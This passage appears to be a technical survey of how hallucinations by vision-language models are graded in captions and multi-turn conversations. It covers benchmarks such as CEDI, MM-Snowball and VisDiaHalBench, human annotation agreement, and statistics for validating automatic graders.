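VALOR-Eval's formulas, applied to the objects, give:

Faithfulness = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

Coverage = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

The telephone passes this test because there is a telephone in the picture. Only the graph shows that its position is wrong. If every edit costs 1, GED_hal is 3: one for the cat, one for the papers and one for the relation "telephone on papers". If there were papers on the desk next to the telephone, faithfulness would rise to 80%, with the cat as the only error, but the graph would still show the error in the telephone's position.

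The full distance for the original picture is 4. The shortest sequence of edits deletes the papers and the false relation, inserts "telephone on desk", and replaces the cat with the chair. That one replacement covers both an invented object and an omitted one, so the full distance doesn't divide neatly into hallucinations and omissions.

A grader with only a list of objects would miss most errors in attributes and relations. Of the errors that people marked in CEDI's conversations, 20% were wrong attributes and 15% were wrong relations, while 62% were hallucinated objects.

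Everything depends on the parser, because the grader never compares the model's actual sentences with the annotation. Li and colleagues checked it by hand on 50 responses. It extracted 231 triplets, of which 210 were correct and 21 were wrong, and it missed another 29:

Precision = 210 ÷ 231 = 0.909

Recall = 210 ÷ 239 = 0.879

F1 = 0.894

They conclude that the parse is reliable, which is probably true for models that hallucinate often. But about one triplet in eleven was wrong, and a wrong triplet can look like a hallucination that the model never wrote. If a model made errors in only 5% of its claims, the parser's mistakes could outnumber the model's. The 29 missed triplets have the opposite effect, since the grader cannot flag an error that isn't in the graph.

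The merged graph also makes it harder to trace an error to the turn where the model made it. Li and colleagues consider their grader unsuitable, or too costly, for judging single turns. To measure the hallucination rate for each turn, they used VALOR-Eval's object faithfulness instead.

### Detectors trained on human-marked text

Another approach skips the splitting and trains a model on examples of marked text. The best-known early dataset is M-HalDetect, by Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They took 4,000 COCO photographs and had InstructBLIP describe each one four times, which gave 16,000 descriptions. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% on practice tasks, marked stretches of each description with one of four labels:

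- **Accurate:** the objects exist, and their descriptions and relations fit the image.
- **Inaccurate:** an object doesn't exist, its description is wrong, or an inference about the image is implausible.
- **Analysis:** a subjective interpretation, such as a remark that the scene shows the vibrancy of urban life.
- **Unsure:** a last resort for passages the annotators could not judge.

The dataset treats unmarked words as accurate, but annotators could leave a few words unmarked in a crowded sentence, so some errors may be mislabeled.

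Gunjal and colleagues then turned InstructBLIP into a detector by replacing its final layer with a classifier. The detector sees the image as well as the text. They tested it on descriptions of 800 photographs that they had kept out of training:

| What the detector judges | Two labels (accurate or inaccurate) | Three labels (with analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 79.2% correct | 71.4% correct |
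| Marked segments | 83.9% correct | 77.2% correct |

The segment figures are better than a user could expect, because people had already marked where each segment began and ended, and the detector only had to decide whether it was wrong. The sentence figures are closer to real use, but about 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucinated, so a detector that marked every sentence as correct would also have been right fairly often.

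The two-label version also gave very high scores to analysis, which is easy to recognize as harmless, so it favoured descriptions that speculated more and described less. Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the three-label version to select answers. When people rated the selected answers, the researchers excluded analysis and calculated the share of the remaining words that were inaccurate.

Human marking is slow. The annotators for FaithScore needed an average of 213 seconds per answer. Later projects have therefore replaced much of it:

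- Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into correct captions and record where they were. About 30% of the first batch failed their standards, so they had GPT-4 clean it. They then trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 to find the errors and correct them.
- *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) keeps real model output but takes the sentence labels from proprietary models.
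- *HalLoc* also uses inserted errors, and trains a detector that gives each word a degree of confidence while the answering model is still writing. This suits borderline cases better than a flat verdict.

The exact position of an inserted error is known, but inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make. HaELM's training data probably had the same weakness.

In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) label the individual words that are hallucinated in 91,869 unedited answers from six vision-language models. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus marked the words independently and agreed exactly on 83% of the answers. People reviewed the disagreements, so an error that both models missed would usually stay unmarked. The researchers also discarded 177 answers with long passages in which they could not tie the hallucination to particular words.

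This task is hard even for recent models when they have only the image, the question and the answer. GPT-6.1-sol, prompted to list the hallucinated words, had an average F1 of 70.5% on answers from five of the models. It also helped write the labels, which probably raised its score. Small classifiers that use the answering model's internal activations reached 57.8% at best. Other projects, including MHALO and ZINA, also test graders that look at the image and mark the exact words.

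### Errors that splitting adds

The simplest way for a grader that splits answers to go wrong is to split too little. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which covers fact-checking of text, reports that a checker often accepted an undivided statement with several parts because the evidence supported some of them. A grader could accept "A man in a red coat is walking two dogs" for the same reason when the image shows only one dog.

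Splitting a response too finely removes context from its claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation, taken from his comments in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker may find him opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare and judge the claim false, even though the original sentence was correct. The paper proposes testing whether the missing context would change the verdict, instead of asking people whether a claim seems complete. Claims about pictures can lose context in the same way. One of FaithScore's examples describes a person on a motorcycle while others walk alongside the road. ChatGPT's list of facts includes "There are others" and "Others are walking", and neither identifies who the others are. The second also repeats part of another fact on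 the list, so a mistake about the walkers would lower the score twice.

Pronouns cause similar trouble. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) tells annotators to replace words such as "it" and "they" with what they refer to, and to keep sentences together if they depend strongly on each other. *MedScore* (2025), on medical answers, checks for the reverse problem, in which the splitter replaces a specific word such as "wrist" with a vague pronoun. Replacing a pronoun can also introduce an error. If an answer reads "A woman is standing next to a girl. She is holding an umbrella", and the splitter writes that the girl is holding the umbrella, the grader may flag a claim that the answering model did not make.

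Graders need to handle opinions and speculation separately from factual claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating all text as verifiable can unfairly penalize a model for examples and hypotheticals. FaithScore avoids this by discarding the analytical pieces of an answer, but it also discards some claims that a reader would want checked. In one of its examples, the answer mentions a white bird, "which is likely a swan", and the quoted part is labeled analytical, so FaithScore would miss the error if the bird were a goose.

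The extraction rules can also change what an answer means. To extract positions, VALOR-Eval instructs GPT-4 to replace verbs with plain spatial relations. If an answer describes people unloading suitcases from a car when they are packing them, GPT-4 could reduce the description to suitcases in a car, and the error would pass. For size comparisons, VALOR-Eval allows GPT-4 to treat the order in which an answer mentions objects as a ranking from largest to smallest, though the order may have nothing to do with size.

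Finally, an answer can mention an object without claiming that it is there. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) collected thousands of such mentions from the captions of five models. Some explain what another object is for (such as "people" in "a bench for people to sit on"), some refer to a picture of the object, some deny that it is present, and some only suggest that it might be. CHAIR counted about half of these mentions as hallucinations. So did THRONE, a 2024 metric that asks a language model whether the caption implies that each object is present. THRONE's language model wrongly flagged at most 14% of the denials for any captioning model, but it flagged more than half of the mentions that only suggested an object or referred to a picture of one.

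This mattered little for older models. Only 1.3% of the objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were ones it didn't claim to see, while 28% of the objects it did claim to see were absent. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model, the figures are 5.0% and 6.6%. If THRONE's error rates on the collected examples also held for ordinary captions, THRONE would correctly flag about 61 hallucinations per 1,000 objects mentioned by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and wrongly flag about 27 objects that the model hadn't claimed to see. Hsu and colleagues tried filtering out such mentions before scoring, but the filter also removed real hallucinations, probably because the newer models word the two similarly.

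## What changes when the answer is part of a conversation?

A reply in a conversation often depends on earlier turns, whereas a caption contains all of its own claims. Li and colleagues grade whole conversations in their CEDI framework. One is about a photograph of a sign that forbids parking from 8 am to 2 pm. The questioner remarked that the hours seemed to be 7 am to 7 pm and asked the model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to double-check. It replied that the sign did indeed state those hours. Li and colleagues class this as a wrong attribute, and report that such errors often occur when a follow-up question leads a model to revise a detail it had right.

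Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the hours in its reply, so a grader could check them against a description of the sign. If it had replied only "Yes, that's right", it would have made the same false claim, but a grader given only the reply would have had no hours to check.

### What the grader needs besides the reply

The grader needs the question and enough of the earlier conversation to work out what the reply refers to. For example, "It is on the left" could be true of the telephone but false of the monitor. One solution is to have a language model use the earlier turns to rewrite each reply as claims that make sense on their own. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) does this for text conversations in which an assistant answers from documents. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, the method correctly judged 81.7% of 2,229 replies from the FaithDial dataset. This fell to 77.2% when the step that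 extracts the claims had no access to the earlier turns.

VISTA also extracts the claims a reply presupposes. For example, it splits "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" into two claims, one about the assistant's knowledge and one about embroidery. A grader of conversations about images needs the same rule, because "He is using a fork" implies that the picture shows a man as well as a fork.

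Users also supply facts that a picture cannot show. Suppose a user mentions that the woman in red is their sister, and the model later writes that the sister is holding an umbrella. The grader needs the user's remark to find the right woman in the description. It should trust the user about who she is, since the description is unlikely to settle that, but not about the parking hours, which are on the sign.

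### Questions with a false premise

A false-premise question assumes something that isn't in the picture. Li and colleagues give the example "What is the man using to eat the cake?" for a picture without a man. The best reply points out that there is no man. A grader that doesn't detect the false premise may rate a reply that names a fork higher, because that reply answers the question.

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built *VisDiaHalBench*, a set of 5,000 five-turn dialogues about edited photographs. In one photograph, they recoloured a white frisbee brown. The first question is about the edited object, and the second is about something related. The third is about "the white frisbee", which no longer exists, and the fourth depends on the third, so the correct answer to both is "unanswerable". The fifth turn repeats the first question but shows the original photograph.

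A program, rather than a language model, grades the answers. It extracts keywords from each reply and compares them with the answer from the scene graph, by exact match and by word overlap. Cao and colleagues had people score the replies in 50 dialogues, and exact match correlated with their scores at 0.79 for LLaVA and 0.75 for GPT-4V. Exact match may still be too strict, because people accepted 45% of GPT-4V's replies in the sample, while its average exact-match score on the whole benchmark was 33%.

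By exact match, GPT-4V answered 39% of the third-turn questions and 18% of the fourth-turn questions correctly. LLaVA got less than 1% of either right. Cao and colleagues then moved these two unanswerable questions to the start of the dialogue, so that no earlier answer could mislead the models. GPT-4V's score on the first of them rose to 44%, but LLaVA scored zero. LLaVA's failure therefore came from the question itself, not from the conversation before it.

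Better information about the picture did not solve the problem either. When GPT-4V received the scene graph instead of the image, it got 99% of the fifth-turn questions right but only 32% of the third-turn ones. A text-only grader is in a similar position because it also reads a description and a question that conflicts with that description. Telling the grader that a premise is false is safer than relying on it to detect the conflict.

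### How CEDI conducts a conversation

VisDiaHalBench fixes its questions in advance. In CEDI, a second model (the examiner, GPT-4o by default) writes them as the conversation goes along. It first invents a user with a goal that fits the picture, such as a driver in a park who needs somewhere to leave the car. It then selects the objects in the scene graph that matter to this goal. At each turn it either picks one of these objects at random or stays with the previous one, and asks one of four types of question:

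- **Regular:** a question about something in the annotation, such as where the telephone is.
- **Follow-up:** a request to confirm or clarify an earlier answer about the same object.
- **Adversarial:** a question about whether something is present when it is absent but common in such scenes.
- **Unanswerable:** a question with a false premise, such as the colour of a cat on a desk where there is no cat.

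The examiner considers the conversation so far when it chooses the type of question. This makes the exchange more natural, but two models never face quite the same test, because different answers lead to different questions. The method also depends on complete annotations. If the annotators overlooked a cat in the image, a model that correctly gives its colour will fail.

Li and colleagues compared these conversations with ordinary captions. They also included a simpler examiner that imitates a set of sample conversations. People then marked the hallucinations in the replies:

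| Model | Per caption | Per CEDI conversation | Per 1,000 characters: captions | Per 1,000 characters: simpler examiner | Per 1,000 characters: CEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 1.44 | 6.78 | 2.23 | 0.69 | 2.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.60 | 9.60 | 2.80 | 1.81 | 4.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | 2.48 | 8.52 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 5.86 |

InternVL3-8B made 4.7 times as many errors in a CEDI conversation as in a caption, mostly because it wrote nearly four times as much text. Its errors per 1,000 characters rose by only 22%. LLaVA-1.5 is a clearer case of conversation making a model less accurate, since its errors per 1,000 characters rose by 72%.

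The simpler examiner's results suggest that multiple turns alone do not produce this effect. Its conversations had fewer errors per 1,000 characters than captions for two of the models, and the same number for the third. The examiner's questions seem to matter more than the conversational format.

Length also explains much of an earlier finding that conversations contain hallucinations more often than descriptions do. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LongHalQA*, had GPT-4V write descriptions of complex photographs and simulated conversations about them. At least one hallucination appeared in 78.8% of the descriptions and 82.4% of the conversations. The descriptions in their dataset average 130 words and the conversations 189. If errors were independent and equally frequent in both, the extra words alone would raise the share from 78.8% to about 90%, so the conversations were, if anything,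 slightly more accurate for their length.

CEDI's trick questions may explain its higher error rates. Most of the errors that people marked were invented objects, which were especially common in adversarial and unanswerable turns. Unanswerable questions also had the highest error rate of the four question types.

However, when Li and colleagues removed both kinds of trick question, the models still made errors. By CHAIR's object-level score, averaged over three models, 48.6% of the objects mentioned in full CEDI conversations were absent from the picture. The figure was 45.2% without the trick questions and 29.1% for captions. VALOR-Eval's measure rose slightly without the trick questions, from 22.2% to 24.3%. Coverage rose too, so the models were describing more of each picture and had more chances to make mistakes.

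### How much the earlier turns add

To isolate the effect of history, Li and colleagues ran five models both with the earlier turns visible and with each question on its own. Without history, 21–25% of the objects the models mentioned per turn were unsupported after the opening turns. With history, the rate started near 26%, rose to 30–32% within the first third of the conversation, and then stayed at about 30%.

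These figures come from an automatic grader, VALOR-Eval's object measure, not the human annotators. They cover only objects, so they would miss the parking hours. The grader judges each turn separately, so an invented cat counts again whenever the model mentions it. Li and colleagues found that models with access to the history repeated and extended their earlier claims and described fewer new things. Some of the difference may therefore come from the same mistakes appearing in more turns. The plateau also gives no sign that errors keep building up as the conversation continues.

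Another of their tests compares each model's accuracy on the same claims in and out of conversation. They turned the claims from each model's conversation into yes/no questions, kept those the annotation could answer, and asked the model each one separately. InternVL3-8B was right on 58.5% of the claims in conversation and 61.7% when asked separately, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 58.4% and 66.9%. The conversation made both models less accurate, but many of the errors remained without it.

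VisDiaHalBench shows a larger effect. GPT-4V got 77% right when asked the fifth question outside the dialogue. Within the dialogue, it got 53% right if it had answered the first question wrongly and 38% if it had answered correctly. A correct answer about the brown frisbee in the edited picture becomes misleading once the original picture, where the frisbee is white, replaces it. This history is unusual because it was true of one picture and false of another. A model could also fail by confusing the two pictures, which wouldn't happen in a conversation about a single photograph.

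#### MM-Snowball

*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for errors that lead to further errors. It has 4,992 six-turn dialogues, 2,000 of them in the test set. The first two turns ask about objects and details. The third falsely assumes that something is in the image, the fourth refers to that thing as "it" or "they", and the fifth asks for an inference based on it. The sixth tells the model to look closely at the image again.

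GPT-5 grades each turn by deciding whether the reply means the same as a reference answer, and outputs only "yes" or "no". Its verdicts correlated with those of three human experts at above 0.85. According to the paper, GPT-5 also receives the image and the dialogue, but the printed prompt mentions only the reply and the reference answer. Comparing these two texts may often be enough here, because whoever wrote the reference answer has already worked out what "it" refers to and whether the question has a false premise. The comparison is less useful for catching an extra false detail in an otherwise correct reply.

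The scores of three of the eleven models show how differently they cope:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 (false premise) | Turn 4 ("it") | Turn 5 (inference) | Turn 6 (look again) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61% | 32% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 33% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62% | 34% | 51% | 14% | 5% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 47% | 52% | 49% | 78% |

Qwen3-VL-8B answered the third turn correctly in 51% of the dialogues and the fourth in 14%. So in at least 37% of the dialogues, it handled the false premise correctly but failed on the next question. Grading only up to the third turn would overestimate how well this model resists false premises.

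Jiang and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the conversation increasingly outweighing the image, and take the recovery in the sixth turn as evidence that the model still has the visual information. This is plausible, but the type of question also changes from turn to turn. All three models in the table lost about 30 points between the first and second turns, before the main false premise appeared. Finer details are probably harder to see than whole objects, and we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from that difficulty and how much from the conversation history. When the researchers removed one of the first two turns at random, the pattern moved earlier in the conversation but kept its shape. This rules out the turn number as the cause, but not the type of question.

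#### MultiVerse

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MultiVerse*, test general ability in conversation, including mathematics and coding, on 647 dialogues of about four turns. For every turn, GPT-4o receives a reference answer and a checklist of yes/no questions, such as whether the reply correctly identifies a graph. It also gives the reply a quality rating from 1 to 10, which Lee and colleagues multiply by ten:

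Score = share of checklist items met × quality rating × 10

A reply that meets 70% of its checklist and gets a 7 for quality scores 49. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 49.6. The paper describes this as a 50% success rate, but it does not mean that half the replies failed. The checklists cover 37 aspects of a reply, including clarity as well as perception, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a hallucination.

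MultiVerse also compares giving a model reference answers to the earlier questions, which is the default, with giving it its own answers. With reference answers, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 9 in the first turn to 32 in the fourth. Models scored much lower when they had to continue from their own answers, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the largest drop (44.64%).

Earlier errors account for only part of this gap. GPT-4o both wrote the reference conversations and graded the replies, and Lee and colleagues suggest that models pick up GPT-4o's style from the reference history. For measuring hallucination, reference history makes comparisons fairer because every model starts each turn from the same point. But it hides any tendency to build on mistakes, which can affect users because their conversations always contain the model's own earlier replies.

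### When an earlier answer can count as evidence

VISTA checks each claim against the document for the current turn and against a store of claims from earlier turns. If neither supports a claim, VISTA labels it as contradicted, lacking evidence, abstention (the assistant declines to answer or expresses uncertainty) or out of scope (mostly opinions and personal experience). It adds only supported and out-of-scope claims to the store. It keeps opinions because a later turn might contradict them.

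In one conversation, the assistant says early on that people called Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll. Later it compares him with Michael Jackson, the king of pop. The document for the later turn covers only Jackson, so the remark about Elvis would lack evidence without the store. Such cases are rare in FaithDial, where removing the store barely changed accuracy.

Keeping unsupported claims out of the store helps prevent the grader from treating an earlier error as evidence. If the store contained everything the assistant had written, a cat invented in the second turn would become evidence for the cat in the third, and the grader would accept the repeated mistake. VISTA's rule doesn't remove this risk entirely, because any claim the grader wrongly accepts enters the store and can support later claims. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that early errors can spread this way.

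In a conversation about a single photograph, earlier answers are less useful as evidence than in VISTA, where the document changes from turn to turn. The grader has the same description throughout, so any claim the description supports in the second turn, it still supports in the fifth. Earlier turns are more useful for resolving references and finding contradictions.

A list of separate claims is not enough to detect contradictions. Lewis and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says in one claim that its brother lives out of town and in another that he lives in the city. The claims alone could describe two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that there is only one. GPT-5 found 15% of the contradictions in a test set when it had the list but not the full dialogue, and 86% when it could also read the dialogue. The same problem arises with images. If an assistant describes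 an empty chair in one turn and a man in a chair in another, the grader needs to know whether there are two chairs to tell if the descriptions contradict each other.

### Counting an error that comes back

In CEDI's picture of the desk without a cat, the examiner asked what colour the cat was, and LLaVA-1.5 replied that the cat sitting on the desk was black. Suppose the user then asks whether it is asleep, and the model says yes. The user asks where the telephone is and gets a correct answer. Finally the user asks whether to move the cat before making a call, and the model again says yes. The number of errors in these four turns depends on what the grader counts:

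| What the grader counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns with an error | 3 of 4 |
| False claims, including repeats | 6 |
| Different false claims (there is a cat; it is on the desk, black and asleep) | 4 |
| Invented objects | 1 |

The number of turns with an error is a fair measure of how often the user was misled, which was three times here. It is less suitable for comparing models, since two of those errors occurred only because the user kept asking about the cat. CEDI's follow-up questions are designed to stay on the same object, so a count that includes repeats depends partly on how often the examiner follows up. Reporting new and repeated errors separately would show whether a model makes many different errors or repeats a few.

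The existing methods count repeated errors differently. CEDI's scene-graph grader merges the whole transcript, so the cat appears once, with its false attributes and relations. The human annotators went through every sentence and would normally have marked a repeated error again. Their count of 6.78 errors per conversation for InternVL3-8B may therefore include the same error more than once.

Grading the whole transcript at once also loses the order of events. If the model describes a cat and later correctly says there is none, a turn-by-turn grader can mark the last reply as correct and record the correction, while a merged graph would probably still contain the cat. But a grader that sees each turn in isolation cannot detect that the model has contradicted itself. A practical compromise is to give the grader the full conversation and ask for a verdict on one reply at a time, though this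 requires more calls to the grader.

The ranking of two models can depend on whether errors are counted per conversation or per character. LLaVA-1.5 made 9.60 errors per CEDI conversation, and 8.52 with OPERA. But the version with OPERA also wrote less, and it made more errors per 1,000 characters (5.86, against 4.82 for the original).

One measure in MM-Snowball is the share of dialogues in which a model gets the third, fourth and fifth turns all correct, so a run of errors across those turns counts as a single failure. Seed-1.6, the best model on this measure, got between 63% and 69% on each of those turns and 42% on all three together. If results on the three turns were independent, the combined figure would be about 28%, so the failures cluster in the same dialogues. Errors that lead to further errors would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if some absent objects were more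 believable than others.

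## How is a grader checked against human annotation?

However a grader counts errors, the count is useful only if the grader flags the right statements. Researchers test this by having people judge some of the same answers:

1. Draw a sample of answers.
2. Write instructions that define a hallucination and settle the borderline cases.
3. Have several people label each answer without seeing the grader's verdicts.
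4. Measure how far these people agree with one another.
5. Merge their labels into a single reference.
6. Compare the grader's verdicts with the reference.

If people label only the answers that the grader flagged, they can tell how many flags were false but not how many hallucinations the grader missed. If they see the grader's verdicts before labeling, they may simply accept them. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend sampling answers from several models, because a judge may have different biases on each. They also advise against adjusting a judge's threshold on the labels later used to test it, and the same applies to a grader's prompt.

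### Labels for answers, sentences and spans

People can label a whole answer, each sentence, or the exact span of text that is wrong. For CEDI, Li and colleagues had annotators mark phrases and then derived the other two kinds of label from the marks. Their results for image captions depend heavily on the unit:

| Model | Captions with an error | Sentences with an error | Share of characters marked |
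|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 80% | 15% | 7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 81% | 18% | 22% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with OPERA | 98% | 45% | 19% |

InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-1.5 look almost equally reliable when scored by caption, but annotators marked three times as much of LLaVA-1.5's text. Adding OPERA makes LLaVA-1.5 much worse by sentence but slightly better by character, because the marks are shorter. The character-level figures and the number of errors per 1,000 characters imply that an average mark covered about 80 characters for LLaVA-1.5 and about 40 with OPERA. Some of that difference may come from where annotators chose to start and stop marking.

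Labels for whole answers are the quickest to collect, and they suit yes/no graders such as HaELM. But they can count a grader as correct when it flags the wrong part of an answer. Suppose an answer about the luggage photograph correctly mentions packing and wrongly calls the SUV red. A grader that flags the packing but not the color still matches the human label, because the answer does contain a hallucination. Span labels would expose the mistake, but they take longer to collect, and people disagree more about where an error begins and ends.

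### Two sets of instructions

CEDI's annotators see the conversation, the image, several captions and a list of objects with their positions. They read every sentence of the model's replies and mark any segment that is wrong, conflicts with the image or is irrelevant to it. The guidelines list four things to check: objects (including how many there are), attributes such as colour and action, relations, and any text in the scene.

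The captions and positions can help annotators notice small objects, but gaps in the description may also cause errors in the human labels. Under the guidelines, annotators check counts and attributes by looking for conflicts with the listed objects and attributes, so a hurried annotator might check the list instead of the picture. If the list omits a dog at the edge of the photograph, that annotator could mark a correct mention of the dog as a hallucination. A text-only grader with the same list could make the same mistake, which would then count as a success for the grader.

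Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators only the image, the question and the answer. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five vision-language models produced 18,400 of them, and people wrote the rest. The questions come from collections designed to be difficult, with unusual pictures (such as three-legged cats) and false premises. Eleven or twelve annotators worked on each language, most of them European university students. After a practice round and a briefing, each labelled about 1,250 answers over a month, so almost every answer received three judgments.

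Because SHEEP counts unverifiable facts as hallucinations, annotators should mark "Thailand" if an answer gives that location for an ordinary tropical beach, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Hedged wording is exempt, but annotators still judge the claim behind it, so they should mark the dog in "it looks like a dog is waiting" if the picture has no dog.

The annotators mark only the characters that would have to change to make the answer correct, and label each span with one of five error types.

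These two sets of instructions can lead to different verdicts on the same answer. The captions for a beach photograph probably don't rule out Thailand, so a CEDI annotator looking for conflicts could accept the claim. A grader that flagged it would then be scored as wrong against CEDI's labels but right against SHEEP's. If the grader's prompt and the annotators' instructions treat unmentioned facts differently, the comparison partly measures that difference.

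### How far people agree with one another

Mickus and colleagues print one French answer with all three annotators' marks. Asked what the black sheep was doing, the model replied that it was grazing with its head down. All three annotators found a hallucination and labelled it an invention. But one marked four phrases totalling 90 characters, another marked 111 characters, and the third marked the whole 168-character answer.

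The paper measures span agreement by dividing the number of characters that both annotators marked by the number that at least one of them marked. For this answer, span agreement averages 0.59 over the three pairs of annotators, even though the annotators agreed on everything else.

Mickus and colleagues merge the labels by recording the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. The words for the black sheep score 1 because every annotator marked them, and the end of the answer scores 0.33 because only one of the three did. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no label can count a stretch as hallucinated if a majority marked it.

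For presence and type, they use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They report it for three sources of answers:

| Source of the answers | Is there a hallucination? | Which type is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers chosen at random | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model answers that another model preselected | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 | 0.63 |

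The figures for type cover only answers in which all annotators found a hallucination. Span agreement on the preselected answers averaged 0.42, or 0.31 when agreement also required both annotators to choose the same type.

The figures for presence are based on the assumption that two people would agree on half the answers by chance. An alpha of 0.41 therefore means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 70% of the answers, and an alpha of 0.57 means about 79%.

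The human-written answers were probably easier to agree on because their writers had instructions to include one type of error and to make sure that annotators could find it in the image. Randomly chosen answers often contain no hallucination, and their errors can be subtler. Even with the human-written answers, annotators sometimes found nothing wrong where a writer had deliberately put an error.

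Agreement on the models' answers also varied by model, from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3, and by language, from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese. A grader tested only on planted errors may look more reliable than it is on ordinary answers.

Human disagreement limits how well any grader can score. Suppose annotators are equally reliable and make mistakes independently. If pairs agree on 70% of answers, each annotator is right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 91% of the time. A perfect grader would then appear wrong on about 9% of answers. Real annotators probably find the same pictures difficult, so their majority may be wrong more often. Li and colleagues report no agreement figure for CEDI's annotators, so it is hard to judge how many of the labels are wrong.

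### One grader, six statistics

Suppose people label 200 answers from one model and find hallucinations in 140 of them. The grader flags 126 of those 140, and also flags 12 of the 60 clean answers:

| | People: hallucinated | People: clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 126 | 12 | 138 |
| Grader passes | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Researchers summarize such a table in several ways, and each statistic hides something:

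| Statistic | Calculation | Result | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | (126 + 48) ÷ 200 | 87% | How much agreement would occur by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.87 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) | 0.69 | Whether the mistakes are misses or false alarms |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 126 ÷ 138 | 91% | Hallucinations the grader missed |
| Sensitivity | 126 ÷ 140 | 90% | False alarms |
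| Specificity | 48 ÷ 60 | 80% | Hallucinations the grader missed |
| Correlation | Flags against human labels | 0.69 | Consistent over- or undercounting |

The 0.576 in the formula for kappa is the agreement expected by chance. The grader flags 69% of the answers and people flag 70%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would label 48.3% of answers hallucinated (0.69 × 0.70) and 9.3% clean (0.31 × 0.30). Kappa is the share of the remaining 42.4% on which they agree. A grader that flagged every answer would reach 70% agreement and perfect sensitivity on this sample, but its kappa would be zero.

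Correlation is more common when the grader outputs a score or a count. Li and colleagues, for example, correlate each grader's score for a conversation with the number of errors that people marked in it. A grader whose error count was always twice the human count would still have a perfect correlation.

### The same grader on a better model

Now suppose the grader judges 200 answers from a model that hallucinates in only 20. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it flags 18 of those 20 and 36 of the 180 clean answers:

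| | First model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 70% | 10% |
| Rate the grader reports | 69% | 27% |
| Precision | 91% | 33% |
| Percent agreement | 87% | 81% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 80% | 90% and 80% |

The grader's estimate of the first model's hallucination rate is accurate only because its 14 misses and 12 false alarms nearly cancel out. For the better model, the grader's estimate is almost three times the true rate, and two thirds of its flags are false. Precision and kappa are lower for the better model even though the grader is just as good at recognizing both answers with hallucinations and answers without them.

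For this reason, Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It contains the same information as Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is 0.70 for this grader. The measured gap between two models equals J times the true gap. Here the true gap is 60 percentage points, so the measured gap is 69% − 27% = 42 points.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges look for 83 policy violations in 1,000 replies. The first catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while the second catches 47 and raises 69. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on J, by 0.61 to 0.49.

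They conclude that the sensitive judge is better for comparing models, but J doesn't account for random variation in the number of flags. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the judge's yes/no flags roughly corrects for this and gives about 1.5 for each judge. The cautious judge would therefore be about as likely as the sensitive one to reveal a small difference between two models.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best available ranking of models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than random guessing, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may differ when all the candidates are fairly good.

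They reject kappa partly because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should match a known truth. That argument is weaker for hallucinations about images, because the human labels are uncertain too.

### Correcting the measured rate

If we know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, we can work back from the rate it reports to the true rate. Its flags include real hallucinations and false alarms:

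observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the better model:

true rate = (0.27 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70 = 10%

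Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that judge answers. They also work out when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. The crossing point is:

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

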